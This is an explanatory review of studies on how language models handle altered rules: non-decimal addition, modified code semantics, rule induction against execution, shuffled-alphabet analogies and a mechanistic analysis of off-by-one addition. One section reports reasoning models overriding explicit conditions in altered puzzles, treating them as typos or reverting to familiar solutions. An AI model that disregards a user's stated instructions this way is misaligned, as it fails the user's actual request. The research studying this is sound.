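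Results from two 2023 papers suggest that even a short description of the base helps. The prompt in *Large Language Models can Learn Rules* (Zhu, Xue and colleagues, 2023) only named the base, while Wu and colleagues' prompt also listed its digits. On two-digit sums without examples, GPT-4 scored 22.2% in base 11 with the name alone and 56.5% with the digits. The difference was much smaller in base 9 (30.6% and 38.6%) and base 16 (72.2% and 74.0%). GPT-4 may have learned the digits of base 16 from text about computing but may have needed the prompt to specify that ten is written as A in base 11. However, the two groups used different sums, and the percentages imply that Zhu and colleagues had only 36 two-digit problems per base.

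Zhou and colleagues introduced algorithmic prompting, which spells out the steps of a procedure, in *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-Context Learning* (2022). The worked solutions in the prompt write out every carry, so the model doesn't have to infer how one line follows from the previous one. Zhu and colleagues wrote their own examples in a similar way. To add EC and DD in base 16, the solution splits both numbers into digits and starts with no carry. It adds C + D to get 19, writes down 9 and carries the 1, then adds E + D + 1 to get 1C, which makes the answer 1C9. GPT-4's score with these examples therefore measures how well it adds when the prompt shows the steps but the model has to work out the column sums.

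### A table that the model writes itself

In Hypotheses-to-Theories, a procedure from Zhu and colleagues, the model compiles the base-9 table from problems with known answers. A person could write out the table in a few minutes, but Zhu and colleagues wanted a method that would also work when nobody has written the rules down.

In the induction stage, the model solves 2,000 training problems, drawn with repetition from 900 two-digit sums. The examples in the prompt include a written-out sum for each column, so the model's solutions do too, and a program can extract these column sums as candidate rules. The program then calculates each rule's coverage, which is the number of solutions that contain it, and its confidence, which is the fraction of those solutions that reach the right answer. If the rule 7 + 2 = 10 appears in 40 solutions and 30 of them are right, its coverage is 40 and its confidence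 is 0.75. Even a correct rule seldom has a confidence of 1, because the model may get the other column wrong.

The program keeps the rules that pass both a coverage threshold and a confidence threshold. For GPT-4, the coverage threshold was 2 in all three bases. The confidence threshold was 0.5 in base 16 and 0.3 in bases 11 and 9, the values that worked best in a search.

In the deduction stage, the surviving rules go at the top of the prompt, with an instruction to use them whenever possible. In the worked examples, each column sum is now looked up instead of calculated. GPT-4 had trouble finding rules in a long list, so Zhu and colleagues grouped them under nested tags, first by whether there is a carry and then by each of the two digits. The model writes these tags before it copies the rule, so it chooses among only a few options at each step.

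No person corrects the rules, so every rule in the library is one the model has already written in at least two of its own solutions. The known answers only help to select the rules. Hypotheses-to-Theories lets the model copy facts that it otherwise produces unreliably, which looks more like drawing out an ability the model already has than teaching it a new one. Zhu and colleagues also say that the method needs a model that already solves roughly 20% of the training problems.

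### How much of the gap the table closes

The table gives the percentage accuracy of the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

| Base | Digits per number | No examples | Five examples | Five examples and rule library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 72.2 | 83.3 | 100.0 |
| 16 | 3 | 26.3 | 71.1 | 94.7 |
| 16 | 4 | 7.7 | 61.5 | 84.6 |
| 11 | 2 | 22.2 | 52.8 | 88.9 |
| 11 | 3 | 10.5 | 47.4 | 71.1 |
| 11 | 4 | 3.8 | 46.2 | 46.2 |
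| 9 | 2 | 30.6 | 75.0 | 86.1 |
| 9 | 3 | 34.2 | 36.8 | 68.4 |
| 9 | 4 | 23.1 | 42.3 | 65.4 |
| Average | | 25.6 | 57.4 | 78.4 |

GPT-4 scored 99.1% in base 10 with five examples in the prompt, so this figure is comparable only with the 57.4%. The gap between the two was 41.7 points, and the library's 21-point gain closed 50% of it. The gain was 20 to 22 points in every base. It closed a larger share of the gap in base 16 (78%) than in base 9 (46%) or base 11 (40%), mainly because base 16 had a much smaller gap to begin with.

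The share of the gap closed by the five examples is less certain, because Zhu and colleagues give no base-10 score without examples. If that score was also 99.1%, the original gap was 73.5 points. The examples closed 43% of it, and the examples and library together closed 72%. But the score was probably lower, since GPT-4's base-10 accuracy without examples dropped to 83.4% on four-digit sums in Wu and colleagues' experiment. If we assume 90% for the mixture of lengths, the shares rise to 49% and 82%.

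Most of the library's benefit came from correct column sums. Zhu and colleagues checked 100 solutions in base 16 by hand. With examples only, GPT-4 made 27 errors, 22 of which involved a wrong rule. With the library it made 7, only 3 of which involved a wrong rule. Other errors fell only from 5 to 4. When adding F55 + 85E without the library, GPT-4 otherwise treated the numbers as base 16 but wrote 5 + E = 19, which is the decimal answer, since E stands for fourteen. With the library, it copied 5 + E = 13 and reached the correct total, 17B3.

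A list of rules might also help just by showing what kind of rule to use, much as randomly labelled examples can reveal the task. To test this, Zhu and colleagues replaced the results in the library with random ones, so an entry might read 5 + A = 7. GPT-4's average fell to 23.7%, below its 57.4% with no library. GPT-4 was evidently using the content of the entries, and it often followed them even when they were wrong.

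GPT-3.5 gained much less. Its average rose from 20.8% to 24.1% with its own library and to 23.7% with GPT-4's, so the quality of the rules was not its main problem. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the model's strong tendency to rely on its prior knowledge, which is mostly decimal. When they moved each lookup into a separate prompt, GPT-4's rules raised GPT-3.5's average from 20.5% to 32.2%, so a table in the prompt evidently helps little if the model doesn't use it during the calculation.

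### Why four-digit sums in base 11 did not improve

GPT-4 scored 46.2% (12 of 26) on four-digit sums in base 11, both with the library and without it. The small sample makes this figure imprecise, but it is lower than results on shorter sums would suggest. If errors in different columns were independent, 88.9% accuracy on two-digit sums would imply about 79% (0.889²) on four-digit sums.

Part of the problem was the library itself. About 20 of its 220 base-11 rules were wrong, and many of these were decimal facts. For example, it contained both 2 + 9 = 11 and the correct 2 + 9 = 10, and both 6 + 6 = 12 and the correct 6 + 6 = 11. The base-16 library had only six wrong entries out of 413, all of them decimal sums such as 9 + 7 = 16. These wrong rules passed the confidence filter, so the solutions they appeared in must have been right at least 30% or 50% of the time, depending on the base. Presumably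 GPT-4 sometimes wrote the decimal sum and then corrected itself in the next step, which the filter can't detect because it checks only final answers. If a tenth of column sums have a wrong entry beside the right one, about a third of four-digit sums will include at least one such column, compared with a fifth of two-digit sums.

The library also has no entries for sums such as 0 + 5 + 1, where a carry is added to a column containing a zero. The two-digit training problems never produce such sums, because nothing is carried into the right-hand column and the left-hand digits are never zero. In base 11, about one in six four-digit sums needs such an entry, though GPT-4 should usually have managed without it.

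But neither flaw explains why a simpler layout did better. When Zhu and colleagues sorted the same rules and left out the tags, GPT-4 solved 65.4% of the four-digit sums in base 11, or 17 of 26. This is what we would expect from its 80.6% accuracy on two-digit sums. The tags improved accuracy on shorter sums in base 11 and on long sums in the other two bases, so it isn't clear why they would hurt here. The difference is five problems, so it may also be partly luck.

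Checking for contradictions might have removed some of the decimal entries. *Failures Pave the Way* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2023) includes such a check in a related method, tuning-free rule accumulation, which builds its list of rules from the model's mistakes as they occur. After a wrong answer, the model explains the right one and turns the explanation into rules of the form "if ..., then ...". It then tries the question again with each rule and keeps only those that correct the mistake. A new rule replaces any old one that it contradicts or duplicates. For each later question, a search program adds the three most relevant rules to the prompt.

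The list holds at most 100 rules. When Yang and colleagues removed this limit, GPT-3.5's accuracy on questions about disability fell from 88.2% to 83.7%. Across seven sets of questions that test for social bias, the method raised average accuracy from 75.4% to 91.6%. These are ordinary tasks, where a typical rule warns against assuming that someone is poor without evidence, so the gain doesn't show that accumulated rules can override a trained habit. Replacing old rules with new ones would not reliably help in base 11, because the newer of two contradictory sums could be the decimal one.

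### Programs in a language with altered rules

A prompt can also state the complete rules of a programming language. These rules, called the language's formal semantics, specify what each kind of instruction does, such as how an assignment changes a stored value. Changing one rule defines a new language, and the rules still determine the correct result of every program. Such a prompt goes further than the one Wu and colleagues used for Python that counts from 1, which stated only the change.

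*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models this way on PLSemanticsBench, a set of programs in a much reduced version of C. Under the standard rules, the best model predicted programs' final values with 90% accuracy. Under altered rules and with more complex programs, accuracy fell by as much as 40 to 60 points. That drop reflects both changes, so it doesn't measure the effect of the altered rules alone.

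The models also struggled to apply the supplied rules throughout the execution of long programs. Only a handful scored above zero, and the best reached 35%. They could have scored so low because they reverted to the original rules or because they lost track over many steps. A code interpreter for the altered language would execute the steps for them, but the task would then no longer test whether the model follows the rules itself.

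*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) describes a simpler test for finding where the difficulty begins. The model receives a program and the rules, and predicts only whether the program will run successfully or stop with an error and, if it stops, which rule it broke. One version of the test swaps the meanings of familiar operators, so that + means subtraction. Another, called KeywordObf, appears to disguise the symbols instead.

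Only a swapped operator has an old meaning to overcome, so the two versions differ in the same way as reversed and arbitrary labels. If models did much worse with swapped operators, their training would be the more likely cause of the errors. Similar scores would suggest that the difficulty lies in applying formal rules.

### Reasoning models that rewrite the question

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied models that ignore explicitly stated conditions in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*. They changed 84 competition mathematics problems and wrote 80 variations on well-known puzzles so that the familiar solution no longer gave the right answer. One puzzle is based on the rabbits that produce the Fibonacci sequence, but states that the first pair is permanently infertile, so the number of rabbits never changes. A reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and calculated the usual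 sequence. Another prompt stated that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, and the model interpreted this as a typing error.

They also measured whether the model's reasoning reflected the condition, which serves the same purpose as a comprehension check. Another language model judged this by comparing the first 15 paragraphs of the reasoning with the question and a correct solution. The table shows the puzzle results, in per cent, for three models from early 2025 that can answer with or without extended reasoning.

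| Model | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Condition taken in without reasoning | Condition taken in with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7 | 37.2 | 84.2 | 96.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3 | 52.8 | 89.3 | 79.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9 | 65.6 | 94.1 | 94.1 |

For Qwen3-32B, reasoning raised the comprehension score by 12 points but lowered accuracy by 30. A fuller explanation of the condition would probably not help much, since the model usually interpreted it correctly and then stopped following it. But Gemini 2.5 Flash did equally well with and without reasoning, and part of Claude's loss may come from misinterpreting the condition.

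Jang and colleagues describe three ways the models went wrong. In some cases, the model kept reinterpreting a simple condition until it fitted the familiar problem. In others, it assumed the question contained a mistake. In the rest, it followed only part of the instructions, usually the latter part or the most conspicuous one. Assuming a mistake is often sensible outside a test, because a user who leaves a word out of a famous puzzle may have done so by accident. A study of altered rules therefore needs to make clear that the change is deliberate.

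The mathematics results are less reliable than the puzzle results because the answer key contains errors. One sample problem is to find every x that satisfies (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2. The key gives 3 and −1, but the denominator is zero at −1, so only 3 is correct. Another is to find the smallest positive value of a fraction made from the digits 1 to 9. The key gives 1/36, although 1/84 is possible. These are two of only six sample mathematics problems in the paper. Such errors could make reasoning look harmful, since a model that reasons carefully is more likely to reject −1 and be marked wrong.

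### Repeating or stressing the rule

If a model understands a rule but ignores it, an obvious response is to insist on the rule. Jang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-32B on the mathematics problems. They added a sentence saying that the question contained no typing errors and that the model must follow the instructions, in three versions based on the three patterns of failure. They also tried cutting off the reasoning after 2,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the altered problems and on the originals, which come from the AIME competition and MATH500, a collection of mathematics problems.

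| Condition | Altered AIME | Original AIME | Altered MATH500 | Original MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 29.6 | 72.8 | 30.6 | 85.5 |
| First hint | 42.7 | 75.7 | 40.5 | 85.5 |
| Second hint | 37.5 | 73.5 | 37.0 | 85.0 |
| Third hint | 36.0 | 69.9 | 32.0 | 87.0 |
| Reasoning cut short | 51.5 | 28.7 | 42.0 | 68.0 |

The first hint closed 30% of the gap on AIME and 18% on MATH500, without lowering accuracy on the original problems. The third closed only 2% on MATH500. All six scores with a hint are higher than those without one, which suggests a real effect, but the AIME set has only 34 problems. The first hint raised the AIME score by 13 points, with reported margins of 6 points without the hint and 8 with it, so chance could account for much of the gain. The answer-key errors also affect these figures.

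Cutting the reasoning short helped more on the altered problems. On AIME, it closed 51% of the gap by the usual formula, but accuracy on the original problems fell by 44 points. Many of the altered problems are much easier than the originals, so stopping early does less harm on them.

Shortening the reasoning doesn't generally stop models from ignoring rules, either. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 26.5% of the altered MATH500 problems at its lowest reasoning setting and 38.5% at its highest, consistent with Nguyen and colleagues' result in base 7. More reasoning gives a model more chances to apply an unfamiliar rule, but also to abandon it.

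The hints state only that the question is correct as written. They never restate the altered condition, so they do not show whether repeating a rule helps. A controlled test would compare a prompt that gives the rule once with one that gives it two or three times, and with one of the same length that repeats something irrelevant. It would also vary the position of the repetition, since Kossen and colleagues found that models give more weight to the examples nearest the question. Neither Jang and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues ran such a test, so whether repeating a rule helps remains an open question.

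## Finding the rule versus carrying it out

A prompt that states the altered rule saves the model from having to find it, but the model must still carry it out. If the prompt contains only solved examples, the model has to do both. It might mistake base 9 for base 8, or recognise base 9 but forget a carry, and the answer would be wrong either way. Naming the base helps a model find the rule, and a table of column sums helps it carry the rule out. Solved examples can help with both if they show the steps.

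An experimenter can test how well a model finds a rule, separately from how well it carries the rule out, by having a computer carry out whatever rule the model proposes. Two groups who tried this in 2023 and 2024 concluded that models were better at finding rules than at carrying them out, but their results support this only for some tasks and models.

### Programs in place of answers

*Inductive or Deductive?* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called SolverLearner. The prompt gives a model eight problems with their answers but no steps. For addition, the prompt states that the base is unknown, and the model must work it out and write a Python function that adds two numbers in that base. A code interpreter then runs the function on the test questions. The model never adds the test numbers itself, so a wrong answer means it found the wrong rule or wrote a faulty program.

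They compared this with three ordinary prompts, which gave the rule alone, the rule with eight examples, or eight examples alone. Three of the tasks came from Wu and colleagues: two-digit addition, sentences with an unusual word order such as "shirts sue hates", and rooms in which the compass directions are swapped, rotated or scrambled. The fourth task, decoding words under three ciphers, has no default version. One cipher sorts a word's letters alphabetically, the Caesar cipher shifts every letter by the same number of places, and the third is Morse code. The table shows percentage accuracy for a November 2023 version of GPT-4.

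| Task | Rule only | Rule and examples | Examples only | Program and interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, base 10 (default) | 99.9 | 86.0 | 54.5 | 100 |
| Addition, base 8 | 60.0 | 57.6 | 25.5 | 100 |
| Addition, base 9 | 69.7 | 71.7 | 26.8 | 100 |
| Addition, base 11 | 55.1 | 54.0 | 26.4 | 100 |
| Addition, base 16 | 81.9 | 86.2 | 43.1 | 100 |
| Five altered word orders | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
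| Ordinary directions (default) | 11.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Six altered sets of directions (average) | 4 | 74 | 70 | 100 |
| Sorting cipher | 72.6 | 77.4 | 75.0 | 100 |
| Caesar cipher | 0 | 6.0 | 58.3 | 100 |
| Morse code | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The programs GPT-4 wrote gave the right answer every time, but GPT-4 often failed when it answered directly, even when the prompt stated the rule. Cheng and colleagues conclude that carrying out a rule is harder for these models than finding it.

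Their best evidence for this comes from a smaller test, in which they gave GPT-3.5 a correct program for each base and asked it to work through the code itself. It got 39.8% of the sums right in base 8, 19.6% in base 9, 15.2% in base 11 and 64.0% in base 16, while the Python interpreter got all of them right with the same code. The model had a complete and correct rule, so these errors must have come from carrying it out. A program also states the rule very fully, but compared with a prompt that only named the base, providing the program closed about a tenth of GPT-3.5's gap in bases 8, 9 and 11, and about half in base 16.

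Cheng and colleagues' examples did little to improve GPT-4's addition once the prompt had named the base. Accuracy rose by two points in base 9 and fell by slightly more than two in base 8, and sixteen examples made hardly any difference. Wu and colleagues' examples had helped an earlier version of GPT-4 far more, probably because they showed the steps. The gap between base 10 and base 9 did halve with Cheng and colleagues' examples, but mostly because accuracy in base 10 fell by 14 points. The gain in base 9 closed only 7% of the gap.

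### Where finding the rule was harder

The addition results also contain evidence against Cheng and colleagues' suggestion that models do badly with examples alone because they carry rules out poorly. Both prompts with examples asked GPT-4 to identify the base and then add, and they differed only in whether they also stated the base. Accuracy was 28 to 45 percentage points lower when the base wasn't stated. It fell even in base 10, from 86.0% to 54.5%. The sums were no harder to carry out, so GPT-4 must have lost these points by failing to find the right base or by doubting it.

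GPT-4 may have found the base so reliably in SolverLearner because it had to do so only once. GPT-3.5's programs for the rooms scored exactly 0% or 100% on every set of directions, as one would expect if a single program answered all the test questions. If so, GPT-4 scored 100% in base 9 by guessing the rule correctly once. With examples alone, it had to identify the base again each time it answered a question.

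The search was also narrow. The addition prompt told the model that the base was the only unknown, so it only had to find one number and put it into a standard program. In the rooms, there are only 24 ways to match four directions to four arrows on a map, and one room with objects in three different directions is enough to identify the right match. Cheng and colleagues chose tasks in which only one rule fits the examples, and they say that addition would become overwhelmingly complex if the model had to consider every rule that fits. Success with SolverLearner therefore doesn't show that a model could discover an altered rule without knowing what kind of change to look for.

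Other models often failed even under these conditions. GPT-3.5 wrote a wrong program for four of the seven sets of directions, and sixteen examples didn't help. One of those four sets swapped east and west. When the prompt stated this change and gave eight examples, GPT-3.5, without writing a program, placed the objects correctly in 86.9% of the rooms. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet solved 71.0% of base-8 sums when the prompt named the base, but the program it wrote for base 8 got none right. But its programs worked for every set of directions, so whether finding the rule or carrying it out was harder depended on the task as well as the model.

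The table's columns don't perfectly separate finding the rule from carrying it out, either. GPT-4 scored only 11.9% with ordinary directions because the prompt gave the room's size, 500 by 500 units, but not where the coordinates start or how far away the objects are. A single example supplies both missing details by placing an object in the east at (500, 250). The rule-only scores for the rooms are therefore weak evidence of how well GPT-4 carries out an altered rule.

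On the Caesar cipher, GPT-4's accuracy was 58.3% with examples alone, 6.0% with examples and the rule, and 0% with the rule alone. If the prompt named the cipher but not the size of the shift, that would explain the 0%. It wouldn't explain why adding the rule to the examples lowered accuracy, since the examples reveal the shift. The name may have led GPT-4 to use a memorised shift, but Cheng and colleagues did not test this.

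They also left chain of thought out of the comparison, because they see it as a way to improve how models carry out rules. This makes the contrast with the interpreter larger than it might otherwise be, because the interpreter carries out every step, while they did not prompt the model to work through any.

### Good rules, badly applied

Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, tried chain of thought. In their method, hypothesis refinement, GPT-4 reads some examples and proposes one or five rules. An interpreter applies each rule to the examples, and the method keeps the rule that reproduces the most. GPT-4 is then shown which examples this rule got wrong and proposes improvements, for up to three rounds. The interpreter then applies the best rule to new questions.

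One of their four sets of tasks, MiniSCAN, gives 14 examples of commands in made-up words and their translations into sequences of colour names, so "dax" might mean RED. When GPT-4 translated new commands directly, it got 61.7% right, but it never got every command in a task right. With three rounds of refinement and one proposal per round, it got 98.2% right and solved 95% of the tasks completely. Scoring whole tasks matters because, as the first result shows, GPT-4 could get many single answers right without following the full set of rules.

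Qiu and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to apply the rules it had proposed itself, without an interpreter. On MiniSCAN, the share of tasks it fully solved fell from over 80% to almost zero. Neither chain of thought nor a majority vote over several answers closed the gap. So for this model and these tasks, a lack of chain of thought probably does not explain why an interpreter helps so much.

GPT-4 was worse at finding rules in the other experiments. On small puzzles in which coloured squares move about a five-by-five grid, refinement produced the right grid 18.7% of the time, compared with 33.1% when GPT-4 answered directly. People described one rule as dropping an object and deleting any row it completes, while GPT-4 wrote a list of conditions about numbers and their neighbours. When its first rule was wrong, GPT-4 usually kept most of it and added an exception. For example, it first proposed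 removing the number 2 from a list, then revised this to removing 6 if it is present and 2 otherwise.

Finding the rule also depended on familiarity. When Qiu and colleagues replaced the colour names in MiniSCAN with more made-up words, GPT-4 did worse, even though the grammar was the same. It also did worse on tasks with lists of numbers when one of the eight examples had a wrong answer, and warning it that some examples might be wrong only partly helped. Altering a task may therefore make the rule harder to find as well as harder to carry out.

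Zhu and colleagues named the base in their prompt and treated each single column sum as a "rule". They found a wrong rule in 81% of GPT-4's errors in base 16. Cheng and colleagues would count a wrong column sum as a failure to carry out base-16 addition, so this result doesn't contradict the claim that carrying out the rule is the main problem. Both groups found that GPT-4 made many of its errors when it already knew the base.

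### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

Finding the rule and carrying it out are harder to separate in analogies between strings of letters. If "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", then "i j k l" should change to "i j k m". The model has to find the rule, that the last letter moves one place forward in the alphabet, and apply it to other letters. In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 solved such problems at least as well as university students, and concluded that it had developed a general capacity for analogy.

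Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 might have seen similar problems in training. They printed a shuffled alphabet in the prompt, which begins x y l k w b and later runs t n j r q a. They also often made the letters move two places instead of one. Under this order, if "x y l k" becomes "x y l b", then "t n j r" becomes "t n j a". GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six types of problem, while 121 students did about as well as on the ordinary alphabet. GPT-3 kept its earlier level only when deleting a repeated letter or sorting a string. These problems can be solved with letters already in the string, whereas the others require looking up a new one.

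Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated the test more systematically. They made 28 alphabets by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and made others from symbols. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75.4% and GPT-4 45.2%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models did worse as the alphabets became stranger. In the comprehension check, GPT-4 always gave the correct next letter in an altered alphabet, and it gave the correct previous letter 97% of the time when the shuffling had affected the answer.

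Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that these problems require a model to count positions in a list, which language models do badly. They tested a version of GPT-4 from early 2024 that could write and run code. It usually used code to count, although nobody had told it to count or to use code for this purpose. With code, it was about as accurate as human participants, whereas GPT-4 without code scored 21.7%. Chain of thought helped less than code. When they told the same version not to use code, it scored 22.5%, so the improvement came from the code and not from some other feature of that version.

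The improvement was also uneven. According to the preprint of the reply, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), GPT-4 with code solved 70 of 120 problems. It solved 19 of the 20 in which the last letter moves forward, but only 6 of the 20 sorting problems and none of the 20 in which it had to replace a letter that broke the sequence. Many of these errors followed another rule that also fitted the example. For instance, the change from "x k l y w" to "x y l k w" could be a sort or a swap of the second and fourth letters. In the published version, 38% of GPT-4's errors were alternatives of this kind, close to the 39% that Lewis and Mitchell had found for people. The low scores on sorting and letter replacement may therefore be due more to GPT-4 using a different rule from the one the experimenters had in mind than to trouble with counting.

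### Whether counting explains the failures

GPT-4's success on the comprehension check doesn't rule out the claim that it failed because it couldn't count. The check only required it to name the neighbour of a given letter, while an analogy first requires it to work out how far apart two letters are. When Webb and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the distance between two letters in the shuffled alphabet, with distances of no more than two places in either direction, it was right only 10.8% of the time, which is worse than random guessing among these distances. GPT-4 could evidently move to the next letter once it knew the rule, but had more trouble measuring the distance between letters, which it needed to do to find the rule.

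GPT-4's mistakes with code fit this explanation. On ten problems that extended a sequence with a letter two places on, it got nine wrong. In those nine, it assumed the distance was one instead of using code to measure it. In the tenth, it measured the distance and got the right answer. Code therefore helped GPT-4 find the rule, whereas in SolverLearner the interpreter only carried out a rule that the model had already found.

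But trouble with counting can't easily explain all of the results. In Lewis and Mitchell's simplest problems, the letters moved by only one place, so a model that assumed a distance of one would have been right. GPT-4 still did far worse than people on these problems, although it had to answer without writing out its reasoning and was an earlier version than the one Webb and colleagues tested.

Lewis and Mitchell also tested GPT-4 on grids of digits with one entry missing. When they moved the gap from its usual place at the bottom right, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people's rose slightly. GPT-4 had correctly located the gap in all nine positions of a sample grid, and this version of the task does not require finding letters in a list. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected accuracy, so an unfamiliar appearance alone does not explain the drop.

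### What the code leaves for the model to do

Webb and colleagues regard counting as a side demand, a skill that the task requires but is not meant to test. Lewis and Mitchell reply that solvers only need to understand what "next" means in the new alphabet and don't need to know that b is its sixth letter. They add that the inventors of letter-string problems deliberately kept arithmetic out of them.

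A full transcript in the preprint shows how GPT-4 used the code. The problem was to change "k w b f" in the same way that "q a h v" had been changed to "q a h m". GPT-4 first wrote code to look up the positions of the letters in "q a h v" and "q a h m", which were 12, 13, 14, 15 and 12, 13, 14, 17. It then wrote in prose that only the last position had changed, rising by two. Finally, it wrote more code to add two to the position of "f" and look up the resulting letter, "t". The code therefore also helped to apply the rule, although Webb and colleagues say that GPT-4 used it only to convert letters into positions.

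In this example, GPT-4 still selected which positions to compare, recognised the pattern and transferred it to the second string. But the code had turned an analogy in a strange alphabet into one between ordinary whole numbers, which are common in training text. Webb and colleagues accept this description and point out that people also solve unfamiliar problems by recasting them in familiar terms. A survey, *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), lists such recasting among the abilities that models seem to lack in new alphabets. With code available, GPT-4 recast the problems without being told to, so it had at least part of that ability.

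Code does much more of the work in addition than in the shuffled alphabet, because in SolverLearner the interpreter does all the carrying. Running the code closes GPT-4's entire gap, which is useful for getting correct sums. This shows that GPT-4 could identify the base and describe the procedure in code, but not that it could follow the procedure itself. In the shuffled alphabet, code mostly removes a demand that is incidental to the task, though it also makes the rest of the task more familiar.

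An experiment without code could test this more directly. The prompt would list each letter of the shuffled alphabet with its position, as in x1, y2, l3. If GPT-4's accuracy rose as much as it did with code, finding positions would have been the main obstacle. A second version would state the rule, so the model would only have to apply it. Neither side in the dispute reports such a test.

Researchers have since begun to score rules and answers separately in reasoning models. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) tests OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on grid puzzles built around simple concepts. The models had to give both the finished grid and the rule in words, with and without access to Python. A correct rule with a wrong grid suggests that the model failed to carry out the rule, while a model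 that gives the right grid but the wrong rule may have used a shortcut, which a score based on the grid alone would count as a success.

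## What happens inside a model that learns an altered rule from examples

Accuracy alone can't show whether a model that has read solved examples follows the new rule from the start or works out the familiar answer and then adjusts it. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, traced the computation inside a model with 9 billion weights as it did a very simple altered task. The model still did ordinary addition first, and the examples then changed the answer, mainly through a small group of components in the later layers. Adjusting the answer this way works for a rule such as "add one to the sum", but it mostly fails in base 8, where the size of the change depends on which columns carry.

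### Off-by-one addition

In off-by-one addition, every answer is one more than the ordinary sum. The model has to continue a prompt such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=" with no explanation of the rule. A model that follows the examples answers 7, and one that ignores them answers 6. The task resembles adding a base-9 column that carries, where the written result is one higher than in base 10 (5 + 8 = 14 instead of 13).

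Ye and colleagues tested six open-weight models from 2023 and 2024, with 7 to 14 billion weights: Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral-v0.1, Gemma-2, Qwen-2.5 and Phi-4. They used 100 test sums with numbers up to 999, and showed the models at most 32 examples for each sum. The right answer never appeared among the example answers, so a model could not succeed by copying.

All six models did better with more examples and gave the ordinary sum less often. Llama-3 and Phi-4 were almost perfect with eight examples. On single-digit numbers, Gemma-2 scored 33% with four examples and 86% with sixteen, while Llama-2, the oldest of the six, reached only 6%. In conference slides, Ye, Ren and Jia (2026) show Llama-3 continuing "2+2=" with 5 after the single example 1+1=3. One example doesn't settle the rule, because 1+1=3 also fits multiplying the sum by 1.5, which would make the next answer 6.

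Gemma-2 and Llama-3 generally did worse as the amount added or subtracted grew, although Gemma-2 did well with ten. This may be because Gemma-2 processes numbers digit by digit, and adding ten leaves the last digit unchanged.

### Path patching

These models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each token has a record, a list of numbers that every layer adds to. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens into the records of later ones, while feed-forward layers process each token's record separately. Gemma-2 has 42 layers with 16 heads each, or 672 in total. After the last layer, the model uses the record of the prompt's last token to compute a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Tokens with higher logits are more probable.

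Path patching identifies which attention heads produce a particular behaviour, and by what route. Ye and colleagues first ran Gemma-2 on an ordinary prompt (1+1=2, 2+2=4, 3+3=) and an altered one that adds 1 to each example answer (1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=). They then reran the altered prompt, replacing one head's output with its output from the ordinary prompt. They let this replacement affect only one destination, such as the final scores or a particular later head. If the answer moves from 7 back towards 6, the route from that head to that destination carries part of the +1. They started with the final scores and worked backwards through the model.

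To measure the effect, let F be the logit of the ordinary answer minus the logit of the altered one. Then

r = (F_patched − F_altered) / (F_altered − F_ordinary).

An r of 0% means the replacement changed nothing, and −100% means it fully restored the preference for the ordinary answer. The first search found ten heads that directly shifted the final scores by more than 2%. One head in layer 39 had an effect of −27%.

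With sixteen examples, F averaged 7.17 on ordinary prompts and −1.26 on altered ones. A difference of d between two logits corresponds to odds of e^d, so Gemma-2's odds were about 1,300 to 1 in favour of 6 after ordinary examples, but only about 3.5 to 1 in favour of 7 after altered ones. Models' predictions were likewise less certain in Kossen and colleagues' tests with reversed labels.

### From the examples to the answer

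The circuit that Ye and colleagues found resembles a simpler one that lets a model continue a repeated sequence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, uses the example ABCAB, where the next token should be C. The simpler circuit uses two kinds of attention head. At C, one records that the previous token was B. At the second B, the other, called an induction head, finds the token recorded as following B, which is C, and makes C more probable as the next token. According to the survey, the mechanism is more complex in larger models.

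An ordinary induction head can only copy, so it can't produce 7 from examples in which 7 never appears. Ye and colleagues propose that Gemma-2 carries over a change to the answer instead, and they call this function induction. It has four stages:

1. At the equals sign of each example, the earlier layers work out the ordinary sum. After "1+1=", the model therefore predicts 2.
2. The next token is 3. Eight previous-token heads look back from the 3 to the equals sign and record the mismatch at the position of the 3.
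3. At the last equals sign, where the model has already drafted 6, six function induction heads look back at the example answers. They pick up the recorded difference and add +1 to the record.
4. Four consolidation heads in the last two layers weigh 6 against 7, and the model gives its answer.

Demonstrations don't change the weights, so these 18 heads and the connections between them must exist before the model reads the prompt. The examples determine what information the heads carry.

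To check the order of events, Ye and colleagues converted the record after each layer into scores, as though that layer were the last. The scores for ordinary and altered prompts began to differ noticeably only after layer 25, and the balance shifted sharply towards the altered answer after layer 38. This fits a model that computes the ordinary sum first and corrects it late. The fourth stage is less certain. When Ye and colleagues added the consolidation heads' output to a different prompt, the combined effect worked against the +1. They say they don't fully understand what these heads do.

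### Removing the six heads

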